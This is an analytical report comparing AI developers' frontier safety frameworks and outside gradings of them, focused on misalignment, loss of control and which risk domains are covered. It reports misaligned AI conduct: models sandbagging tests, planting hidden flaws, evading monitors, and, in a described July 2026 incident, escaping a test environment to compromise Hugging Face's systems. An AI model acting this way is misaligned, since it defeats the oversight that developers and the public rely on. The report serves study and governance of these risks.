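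OpenAI measures dangerous capabilities using versions of a model that almost never refuse. These versions may have different tendencies from the model people will use, so their test results are weak evidence of how the released model will behave.

Capabilities are also easier to forecast than propensities because they usually grow from one model to the next. Google DeepMind can therefore set alert thresholds slightly below its Critical Capability Levels. Propensities can change in either direction when a company changes its training. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than the less capable Sol, but its next model may not be better still.

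A company can avoid part of the problem by assuming that a model has bad goals and testing whether it could act on them. OpenAI suggests one possible test of its monitoring, in which testers train a deliberately hostile agent and check whether the monitors catch it. The result does not depend on what the real model tends to do. This approach stops working once a model can beat every monitor the company can build, because the company then has to rely on the model's good behaviour.

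### How OpenAI divided model autonomy

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI split its old "model autonomy" category, apart from AI self-improvement, into two Research Categories, Long-range Autonomy and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation. Neither has binding responses.

Long-range Autonomy covers a model that can, without human direction, carry out a long series of actions sufficient for a High-level threat such as a cyber attack. Because this definition depends on the Tracked Categories, a model that could run a harmless business alone for a year would not qualify.

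In OpenAI's framework, Autonomous Replication and Adaptation covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm. It applies whether or not someone told the model to do these things. However, OpenAI excludes models that also use capabilities from a Tracked Category. For example, a model that spread by breaking into computers would fall under Cybersecurity instead. This avoids counting the same danger twice, but it leaves mainly models that spread by other means, such as renting servers with stolen money.

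OpenAI has no category for misalignment itself. It treats a misaligned model and a malicious user as two ways a tracked danger could lead to harm. This makes sense for biological weapons, because a model with bad goals could not make one without the relevant skill. It works less well for sabotage, because a model could falsify the results of safety research without reaching OpenAI's thresholds for biology or cyber attack. Anthropic has a threshold for that danger.

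### When OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment

The beta framework's only sentence on alignment asked for dependable evidence that a model would not begin Critical-level tasks unless explicitly instructed to. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman considered version 2 much better because it prominently included the risk from misaligned models used inside the company. But he pointed out that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment.

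The safeguards that OpenAI lists for each category at the High level support his reading.

| Tracked Category | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Required | Required before external deployment | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Required for external deployment | Required for large-scale internal deployment |
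| AI self-improvement | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

Other passages in version 2 complicate this account. Stein-Perlman himself noted one in a footnote, where he discussed the "potential" report on misalignment safeguards that OpenAI attaches to Long-range Autonomy. He found it unclear whether OpenAI would require the report, or even when it would measure the capability.

OpenAI's general procedure suggests the same conclusion. For each deployment, the company identifies the plausible ways severe harm could occur, then chooses safeguards for each one. It names a misaligned model as one of the main ways, and its example safeguards are for High capability in "any of our Tracked Categories". It also says its approach to Critical capabilities will have to withstand misalignment as well as malicious people.

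Stein-Perlman is therefore right that cybersecurity is the only explicit trigger, but OpenAI could require the same safeguards for a biology model under its general procedure, and arguably must if the model could carry out an attack by itself. Outsiders can hold OpenAI to the explicit requirement for cybersecurity, but in the other two categories the company decides which paths to harm are plausible.

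The omission is hardest to defend for AI self-improvement, because a model that does much of a company's research has unusually good opportunities to tamper with its successors or with safety tests. Stein-Perlman wanted internal use of such models to trigger safeguards against misalignment too.

He also criticised what OpenAI would accept as proof of safety. For each path to harm, OpenAI may rely on one or more of five claims:

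- The model cannot carry out the harmful task autonomously.
- It consistently applies human values.
- It consistently follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- People and other AI systems reliably oversee it.
- It lacks the access it would need.

The claims about values and instructions worried Stein-Perlman most. OpenAI might support them with behavioural tests or the record of earlier models, but neither would reveal a model that misbehaved only rarely and outside tests. His objection is strong if OpenAI relies on one of those claims alone, but weaker if it combines them with oversight and restricted access, which could limit the damage even if OpenAI is wrong about the model's values. Version 2 allows both approaches and does not specify how much evidence is enough.

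### OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers

In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI sets out three largely exploratory tiers for loss of control.

| Tier | General ability | Awareness and evasion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliably completes complex tasks with many steps, but falls short of human experts | Shows basic awareness of its situation when prompted, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios | Subtly underperforms in a test when told to |
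| 2 | Broadly matches a human expert on complex, sustained tasks | Can reliably evade detection by a variety of methods, including monitoring of its reasoning | Inserts hidden flaws that survive expert review |
| 3 | Outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods | Is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out evasion | Acquires resources and expands despite active countermeasures |

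The tiers combine long-range action, evasion of safeguards and, at the top, the acquisition of resources. OpenAI names misalignment as one source of loss of control, but it defines the tiers almost entirely by what a model can do, so a model could reach Tier 3 without misbehaving.

Setting the tiers this way lets OpenAI recognise a danger before a model misbehaves. But each tier combines general ability with evasion, and OpenAI does not say where it would place a model that is expert at one and mediocre at the other. This omission matters for Astra, whose ability to underperform undetected resembles the evasion described in Tier 2, whatever its ability on other tasks.

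Another difficulty with Tier 3 is that a model stealthy enough to belong there could hide the evidence that it does. OpenAI would have to infer the tier because its monitors had failed against models it deliberately made hostile, or because it could not rule the tier out.

OpenAI attaches no specific safeguards to the tiers, but its general rule is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and "in some cases" internal models that might circumvent oversight. OpenAI does not specify which cases.

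### Google DeepMind's move from autonomy to stealth

In February 2025, Google DeepMind replaced its autonomy level with a section on deceptive alignment, shifting the emphasis from what a model might do in the outside world to its possible actions toward its overseers.

Google DeepMind now has a separate threshold for that concern, the Stealth and Situational Awareness Tracked Capability Level (TCL). A model reaches it if the model is good enough at discovering and using relevant details of its setting, and at getting around basic oversight, that the company "cannot rule out" that it could significantly undermine human control without further safeguards.

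This wording favours caution because doubt counts towards reaching the level. Google DeepMind must then assess the risk periodically, including the risk from high-risk internal uses such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. If the remaining risk from internal use is unacceptable, the company adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

The company considers propensities when it decides whether to accept that risk. It can accept the risk if its safeguards are good enough, or if it judges that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed to cause significant harm. The second option is reasonable in principle, because a capable model without harmful tendencies is much less dangerous. But the company could end up relying on propensity tests to make that judgement, and models that reach this level are good at noticing their circumstances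 and evading oversight. Their good behaviour in tests is therefore less convincing than that of weaker models.

It is also odd to make this level a TCL, because TCLs are for harm that is significant but not severe, and a model that significantly undermined human control might do much worse. Google DeepMind says that misalignment risks only begin to arise at this level and may become severe when a model can greatly accelerate or automate AI research, which is where it sets Critical Capability Levels. As a result, a very stealthy model that is poor at AI research would need no safety case for misalignment. This is a gap if such a model could do severe harm in another way, such as by attacking computer systems.

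### Anthropic's move from replication to sabotage

Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Whether a model is above the new threshold depends partly on how people use it. The same model could therefore be above the threshold when it helps to train its successor but not when it answers questions on a website.

A model meets the threshold if it could plausibly carry out serious sabotage when someone directs it towards that goal, "either deliberately or inadvertently". It does not need to have a harmful goal itself. Anthropic recommends that developers then address propensity by arguing that their systems will not in fact commit such sabotage.

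At first, a developer may be able to base this argument mainly on what its model cannot do. As models improve, Anthropic expects developers to add restricted access, code review, monitoring, and evidence that models lack the propensity to deceive or sabotage. This order makes sense because evidence about propensities is the weakest of these, and developers would rely on it only when they had to.

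Anthropic acknowledges that weakness and declines to guarantee that it will always be able to make the argument, because AI systems may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. For automated research, it also warns that AI systems may do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, in which case developers should consider that much of their key evidence may be suspect.

The other developers also differ in what they measure. Meta's loss-of-control outcomes concern a model's ability to weaken oversight, while xAI's 2025 threshold was a rate of dishonesty, which measures how a model tends to behave.

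### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

The incident combined independent action, a cyber attack and a failed safeguard, but it did not necessarily involve a hidden goal. CNA described it as an example of how models can break rules while pursuing goals people assigned them. A company that looked only for models with hidden goals might miss this danger.

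The table applies the current frameworks to a similar incident at each company.

| Document | Closest category | Duty that would follow |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Cybersecurity, if the model was High | Security controls, plus safeguards against misalignment if the test counted as large-scale internal deployment |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Loss of control | Investigation, and a report to the authorities if the law requires one |
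| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL | Periodic risk assessments, with added safeguards for high-risk internal use if necessary |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, but only if the model also had extensive access and people relied on it heavily | A published analysis, if the company had deployed the model internally and it posed significantly greater risks than earlier ones |

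Under the Preparedness Framework, the result depends on the model's cyber rating and on what OpenAI counts as deployment. OpenAI had treated models as High in cybersecurity since February, so the model may well have been at that level. OpenAI already required workload isolation and network segmentation for High models. It designed these controls mainly against human attackers, but they also apply to a model trying to escape. On that reading, OpenAI had a relevant rule, but the controls were too weak or incomplete.

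The requirement for safeguards against misalignment is less certain to apply, because OpenAI does not define "large-scale internal deployment" and a safety test may not count as one. Two Research Categories, Long-range Autonomy and Undermining Safeguards, describe the behaviour more closely, but OpenAI lists only potential responses to them. Autonomous Replication and Adaptation probably would not apply even if a model had used the other company's computers to keep itself running, because of the exclusion for tracked capabilities.

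Timing is also a problem. A company tests a model partly to find out whether it has reached a threshold, and the threshold determines how strongly the company must contain the model. If the model is dangerous enough to escape from the test, the company needs the stronger containment before it has the result that would require it. OpenAI can apply its framework to a model still in development if its forecasts suggest a severe risk, but this helps only if the forecasts are correct.

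The incident best fits OpenAI's legal document, whose definition of loss of control includes a model that evades its developer's controls. But the model was unreleased, so the ordinary risk assessment would have applied only if this was one of the internal cases that OpenAI includes. The duties to investigate and report would begin after the damage had occurred.

Google DeepMind's cyber level would add little, because it concerns misuse and requires deployment safeguards only for external release. The stealth level fits better if the model could circumvent basic oversight. However, Google DeepMind requires misalignment risk to be acceptable for external and high-risk internal deployment, "not further development". It defines internal deployment as a release to employees, so a test by the developer might also fall outside this requirement.

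Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold, and its misalignment threshold was not written for cases where a model under test breaks into an outside company. Such a model should have little access to sensitive assets, and the breach would not usually raise the odds of a global catastrophe irreversibly. Still, the breach would be evidence that the model can act independently in the way the threshold describes. If Anthropic determined that an internally deployed model posed significantly greater misalignment risks than those it had already analysed, it would have 30 days to publish an analysis. Neither this duty nor the threshold would require Anthropic to stop the test.

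According to Axios, Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented the misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Axios added that every major AI laboratory had recently reported cyber incidents. Anthropic may have better safeguards than its policy requires, but outsiders cannot tell this from the policy.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI first responded by pausing the use of frontier models in its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided for each workload whether it was safe to resume.

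In its post of 18 August, OpenAI described longer-term changes to containment, monitoring and training. It now isolates untrusted code more strictly and has designed its network so that compromising one component should not be enough to reach the internet or other internal systems. It has also removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and is investing in using its own models to test these boundaries continuously.

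The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI admitted it never monitored the model that escaped. In its own post, OpenAI acknowledged only that its earlier monitoring had gaps. Under the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning.

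OpenAI also says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It is improving its reward systems to discourage unsafe behaviour more reliably, and training models to be more honest about their actions and limitations. This is partly to reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without achieving what its developers wanted.

These changes address some of the gaps in the Preparedness Framework. The wider monitoring does not depend on a model's rating in cybersecurity or biology, and OpenAI can monitor for a harmful propensity without first showing that the model has one. The staged process that OpenAI described in November also addresses misalignment, both inside the company and after release.

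The August post does not specify how much evidence of alignment is enough to continue training, so Stein-Perlman's objection to version 2 still applies. Containment and monitoring reduce the damage if that evidence is wrong, but they may come to depend on evidence of alignment too. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. If the defending models shared the tendencies of the models they were monitoring, both could fail in the same way, so OpenAI would also need good evidence about the defending models' tendencies.

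## How outside analysts judged the choice of domains

Outside analysts have complained that the companies' lists leave out domains, that the companies don't explain their choices, and that they have no good process for finding dangers nobody has listed yet. Each complaint needs a different remedy. For example, a company that adds manipulation to its framework fills a gap, but it may still not explain why it leaves out fraud, and it may be no better at noticing new kinds of danger.

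Systematic assessments are recent. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) proposed grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, when only four companies had published a framework. They found one earlier proposal for such criteria and did not grade any frameworks themselves.

### How the analysts read the frameworks

In its comparison of safety frameworks, updated on 9 December 2025, METR quotes twelve policies side by side and identifies which elements each contains, without grading them. All twelve include safeguards for deployment, for example, but METR found conditions for halting development in only eight. In *Published company policies*, its index of the documents, METR states that listing a policy is not an endorsement.

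*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the frameworks of the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk. A framework gets 0 per cent on a criterion it doesn't mention and 100 per cent if it meets the highest standard. The criteria come from a 2025 proposal, which three of the researchers had helped to write, for adapting risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent overall, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

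The choice of domains has little effect on these totals. Covering the known risks, justifying exclusions and looking for unknown risks before release each count for 5 per cent of the total, and looking for new risks after release counts for 1.25 per cent. A company could score zero on all four and still reach almost 84 per cent overall. The table therefore gives the separate scores, in per cent.

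| Company | Covers known risks | Justifies exclusions | Looks for unknown risks before release | Looks for new risks after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50 | 25 | 0 | 5 |
| OpenAI | 75 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| G42 | 25 | 25 | 7 | 25 |
| Meta | 25 | 10 | 0 | 63 |
| Google DeepMind | 75 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Microsoft | 25 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Amazon | 25 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| xAI | 50 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| NVIDIA | 25 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
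| Magic | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Naver | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cohere | 10 | 10 | 0 | 25 |

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examined one document, version 2 of OpenAI's framework, in more detail in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They borrowed the idea of an "affordance" from psychology and design research, where it describes what an object makes possible for a particular person in particular circumstances. A football makes a game possible only for people who know how to play and want to.

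They applied this idea to the framework's wording, classifying each passage by whether it requests, demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows an action by OpenAI's chief executive, its Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. In this scheme, people can work around a request but not a demand or a refusal.

### Missing domains

Whether a domain is missing depends on the list an analyst starts with. Stelling and colleagues looked for four domains: cyber attack, CBRN weapons, manipulation, and automated AI research with the related risk of losing control. Only Google DeepMind covered all four, and it scored 75 per cent. OpenAI received the same score, partly because it divides the risks from autonomous models into several categories.

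Coggins and colleagues used a much longer list, the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 categories. They concluded that OpenAI requests some evaluation in three of the categories and some research in another three. In the other 18, the framework only allows OpenAI to run evaluations. These include fraud and targeted manipulation, loss of privacy, concentration of power, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems. Even in the category for weapons and cyber attacks, OpenAI does not request tests of whether its models can help with lethal autonomous weapons or powerful explosives.

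OpenAI therefore ties for the highest coverage in one study and covers an eighth of the categories in the other, although both teams read the same text. Both teams also refer to the same classification, the repository. Stelling and colleagues cite it as an example of the literature a company should consult, but they reduce it to a short list for chatbots.

The count of 24 makes OpenAI's list look narrower than it is. The categories differ greatly in how much harm they could cause, and a policy about harms on the scale of thousands of deaths has little reason to cover a model that works less well for some groups of users. OpenAI also describes its framework as one part of a larger "safety stack". Coggins and colleagues acknowledge that the company tested o3 and o4-mini for problems such as bias and hallucination outside the framework. The longer list is more useful as a set of candidates,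 because a reader can check which of OpenAI's criteria each of the 18 categories fails.

The shorter list has the opposite weakness. It is close to the EU Code's four specified risks and to the domains companies already discuss, so a framework could score well on it while omitting a danger the whole industry had overlooked.

The analysts also disagree about what it means to cover a risk. METR lists cyber operations among the threat models in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, whereas Stelling and colleagues criticise Anthropic for not prioritising cyber operations in the same version. Both descriptions are defensible, since Anthropic promised to investigate the risk but set no threshold for it. Stelling and colleagues are more generous to OpenAI, describing Long-range Autonomy and Sandbagging as "tracked subcategories", although these are Research Categories with no binding thresholds. Coggins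 and colleagues separate research from evaluation, which describes OpenAI's promises more accurately.

Some of the scoring contains mistakes. For example, Stelling and colleagues credit Amazon with covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but then say that it leaves out radiological and nuclear risks. Amazon's low score would be reasonable even without this mistake, because its framework has no domain for manipulation or loss of control.

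### Unexplained choices

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies do not explain why they leave risks out. Five of the twelve scored zero on this criterion, and OpenAI scored highest, at 50 per cent. For full marks, a company that leaves out an expected risk must support the decision with research literature, its own published threat modelling or the judgement of named outside experts. It earns further credit for stating what would lead it to add the risk later.

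The researchers praise OpenAI and Meta for publishing criteria but object that neither company explains why the risks it excluded don't meet them. The objection is fair for persuasion, which OpenAI removed without saying which criterion it failed, but too harsh for nuclear weapons, because OpenAI describes the physical barriers and the classified information that make the risk hard to study.

Meta scored only 10 per cent, although its tests closely match OpenAI's. OpenAI's higher score probably reflects its Research Categories, which are risks that the company might track later. Meta's 2025 framework had no such list.

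Cohere openly excludes nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating models because, it says, studies of these dangers are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". This resembles OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable, yet Cohere scored only 10 per cent. Stelling and colleagues object that Cohere does not say how it reached the decision or what would change it. Their objection is reasonable, but Cohere at least gives a reason that readers can dispute. Amazon gives none for leaving out manipulation, so the ten-point gap between the two companies' scores seems small.

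The criticism of Anthropic is less convincing. Stelling and colleagues call the company "particularly weak" on why it prioritised some risks over others, and give cyber operations as their example. But version 2.2 of its framework gave two reasons for how it treated cyber operations: the right threshold was unclear, and the same abilities would help defenders. A stronger criticism would have been that Anthropic gave no evidence for the second reason.

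Google DeepMind's score of 10 per cent on this criterion is hard to reconcile with the scoring rules. A company can also satisfy the criterion by covering every expected risk and dividing loss of control into more specific dangers, since it then has no exclusions to justify. Stelling and colleagues say that Google DeepMind did both, though they may have thought it did not divide loss of control finely enough. Full marks would have added 4.5 points to the company's overall score of 20 per cent and moved it clearly ahead of Meta, which scored 21 per cent. The low mark is easier to defend as a judgement on how Google DeepMind chose its domains, which the GovAI review also found under-explained.

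Coggins and colleagues accept that OpenAI gives reasons for its choices, but think the reasons are bad. They argue that a capability can enable severe harm without being measurable, net new, or instantaneous or irremediable, so OpenAI should improve its criteria and evaluate many more risks.

They are right that these three tests do not measure how much harm a capability could do. A familiar danger that grows slowly can still kill thousands of people. But OpenAI has a separate test for severity and uses these three to decide which risks are worth tracking. To show that the tests are wrong, a critic would need an example of an excluded risk for which evaluations and a threshold would help. Coggins and colleagues do not work through such an example, but the manipulation of a single powerful official, discussed earlier, may be one.

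### Searching for unknown risks

Companies scored lowest on finding risks that nobody has identified yet. Nine scored zero on doing this before release, and none scored above 10 per cent. Stelling and colleagues looked for a commitment to open-ended red teaming or a similar process. In open-ended red teaming, testers explore what a model can do without working from a fixed list of dangers. They also looked at how much time, access and expertise the testers would have.

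Amazon received its 10 per cent for writing that expert testers are "critical in surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities". The statement shows that Amazon knows testing can reveal surprises, but it does not commit Amazon to looking for new kinds of risk.

Stelling and colleagues say the gap matters because AI companies may not always be able to improve their safety practices by learning from accidents, as older industries did. Citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they argue that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global. A company would have to find such dangers before the first accident.

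Copying competitors would not solve this problem. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent overall, three times the median. But it would score 10 per cent on finding unknown risks before release, because no company has a good practice to copy.

However, suitable methods do exist. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in research from 2022, but received no credit because its framework does not promise to continue the practice. OpenAI's 2023 beta framework included a "workstream" for identifying and adding new categories of risk. Stelling and colleagues say that OpenAI would have scored higher if it had kept the workstream in version 2. Mowshowitz, who used very different methods, also criticised its removal.

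Meta did much better at looking for new risks after release. It plans periodic threat modelling and workshops with experts, and it is willing to add "entirely new risk domains" to its framework. But Stelling and colleagues point out that part of this process starts only when a model can enable someone to carry out an entire threat scenario. Meta could miss a model that gives dangerous help with only some of the steps.

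A longer list of domains would not fix this weakness, because even if OpenAI evaluated all 24 categories in the MIT repository, it would cover only risks that researchers had already described. The wider monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 may help more, because it covers misbehaviour in any domain. But it is designed to catch particular incidents, and OpenAI would still need a way to decide when an incident reveals a new kind of risk.

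### Whether a place on the list guarantees anything

Coggins and colleagues also argue more broadly that OpenAI's framework does not guarantee protection even against the risks it tracks. They say its evaluations are requested rather than required, mainly because the framework leaves so much to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses. Leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group, decides how many resources the work receives, and can overrule the group or act without it.

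The board's safety committee can reverse decisions, but Coggins and colleagues doubt its independence because they believe the chief executive helps lead it. They rely on OpenAI's announcement from 2024, when it formed the committee, which is weak evidence of who led the committee when they wrote their paper more than a year later.

Stelling and colleagues read the same passages much more favourably, giving OpenAI 90 per cent each for its advisory group and for oversight by the board. They scored whether a framework describes a suitable body and its role, whereas Coggins and colleagues asked whether that body could stop a determined chief executive, so the two judgements are compatible.

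Coggins and colleagues weaken their case by also arguing that the framework cannot require anything because it is "nothing more than a PDF file". By that reasoning, no written rule, not even a statute, could require anything until someone enforced it. The evidence about who can overrule whom is much more informative, because it would differ between a strict framework and a loose one.

Their claim that OpenAI "encourages" the release of models with "Medium" capabilities for severe harm is also too strong. OpenAI removed the Low and Medium levels in version 2, saying they had played no operational part in its work. Version 2 sets no extra requirements below High, so "allows" would be more accurate. The beta framework did accept models rated Medium for release, but that rating did not mean a model had a moderate chance of killing thousands of people.

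The point about discretion still holds, because OpenAI's leaders decided what the framework required when the company restricted its work on Astra in August 2026. The restriction shows that a company may act even when nothing guarantees it will. California's SB 53 does not seem to remove this discretion, because it binds OpenAI only to its separate legal document.

There are arguments for discretion. Stelling and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Holden Karnofsky about version 3 of Anthropic's policy for the view that overly rigid commitments can distort how a company assesses risk. They also cite a 2025 warning from the Frontier Model Forum that fixed thresholds could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors went ahead with weaker safeguards.

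Both arguments concern what a company has to do once a model becomes dangerous. Neither is a reason for a company to keep quiet about how it chose its domains. A company could publish its reasons for leaving out manipulation and still change its mind later, so even if the case for flexibility is right, it does not rebut the complaint about unexplained choices.

### How far the scores depend on the standard

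Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural for such a young field. They also suggest that the benchmark suits some criteria better than others. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so an AI company that lacks them has probably chosen not to adopt a known practice. No company in the study stated in advance what likelihood and size of catastrophe it would accept, but doing so may require methods that nobody has developed for AI.

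To explain why it excluded a domain, a company only has to write down a judgement it has already made. Like appointing an auditor, this does not depend on scientific progress in the way that calculating the probability of a catastrophe does. The low scores for justification are therefore harder to blame on an immature science. The scores for finding unknown risks are a mixed case, because a company could easily promise to look for such risks, but nobody knows how much a thorough search would find.

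A company's rating depends as much on which documents analysts read as on the criteria they apply. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard of AI companies, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators in six areas, also rated Google DeepMind higher. The scorecard and the index cover a company's wider safety work, including its research, while Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks. Their narrower reading helped Meta because its framework describes threat scenarios and later monitoring in more detail than Google DeepMind's.

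SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, drew on all of a company's public documents. SaferAI later narrowed the scope because large companies publish more, and because a research paper may describe something a company did once and never promised to repeat. Readers therefore cannot compare the two sets of ratings to see whether a company has improved.

G42's third place also warrants some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. The high score may be deserved, but G42 had help from people who knew what SaferAI considers good practice.

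### Findings that newer frameworks have overtaken

Several companies changed their lists of covered domains in 2026, after the analysts had assessed the earlier versions. The changes address some complaints about missing domains, but the companies' explanations for their choices have improved less.

| Finding | What has changed | What remains of the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic covers CBRN weapons, AI research and cyber operations (METR) | Since February 2026, its policy has omitted nuclear, radiological and cyber risks and included sabotage | Anthropic has published criteria for assessing threat models, but has not explained these removals |
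| Meta does not mention loss of control (Stelling and colleagues) | Meta added it as a domain in April 2026 | Meta still gives no specific reason for leaving out manipulation |
| xAI leaves out manipulation and automated AI research without a reason (Stelling and colleagues) | xAI named manipulation as a domain in June 2026 | Automated AI research is still missing |
| Only Google DeepMind covers all four expected domains (Stelling and colleagues) | Microsoft added loss of control and manipulation in February 2026 | Microsoft has no thresholds for either addition |
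| OpenAI does not request evaluation of manipulation (Coggins and colleagues) | OpenAI named the risk in its separate legal document in May 2026 | That document has no risk tiers for manipulation, and the Preparedness Framework is unchanged |

The findings about OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Amazon's framework are the least outdated, because neither company appears to have replaced the version the analysts read.
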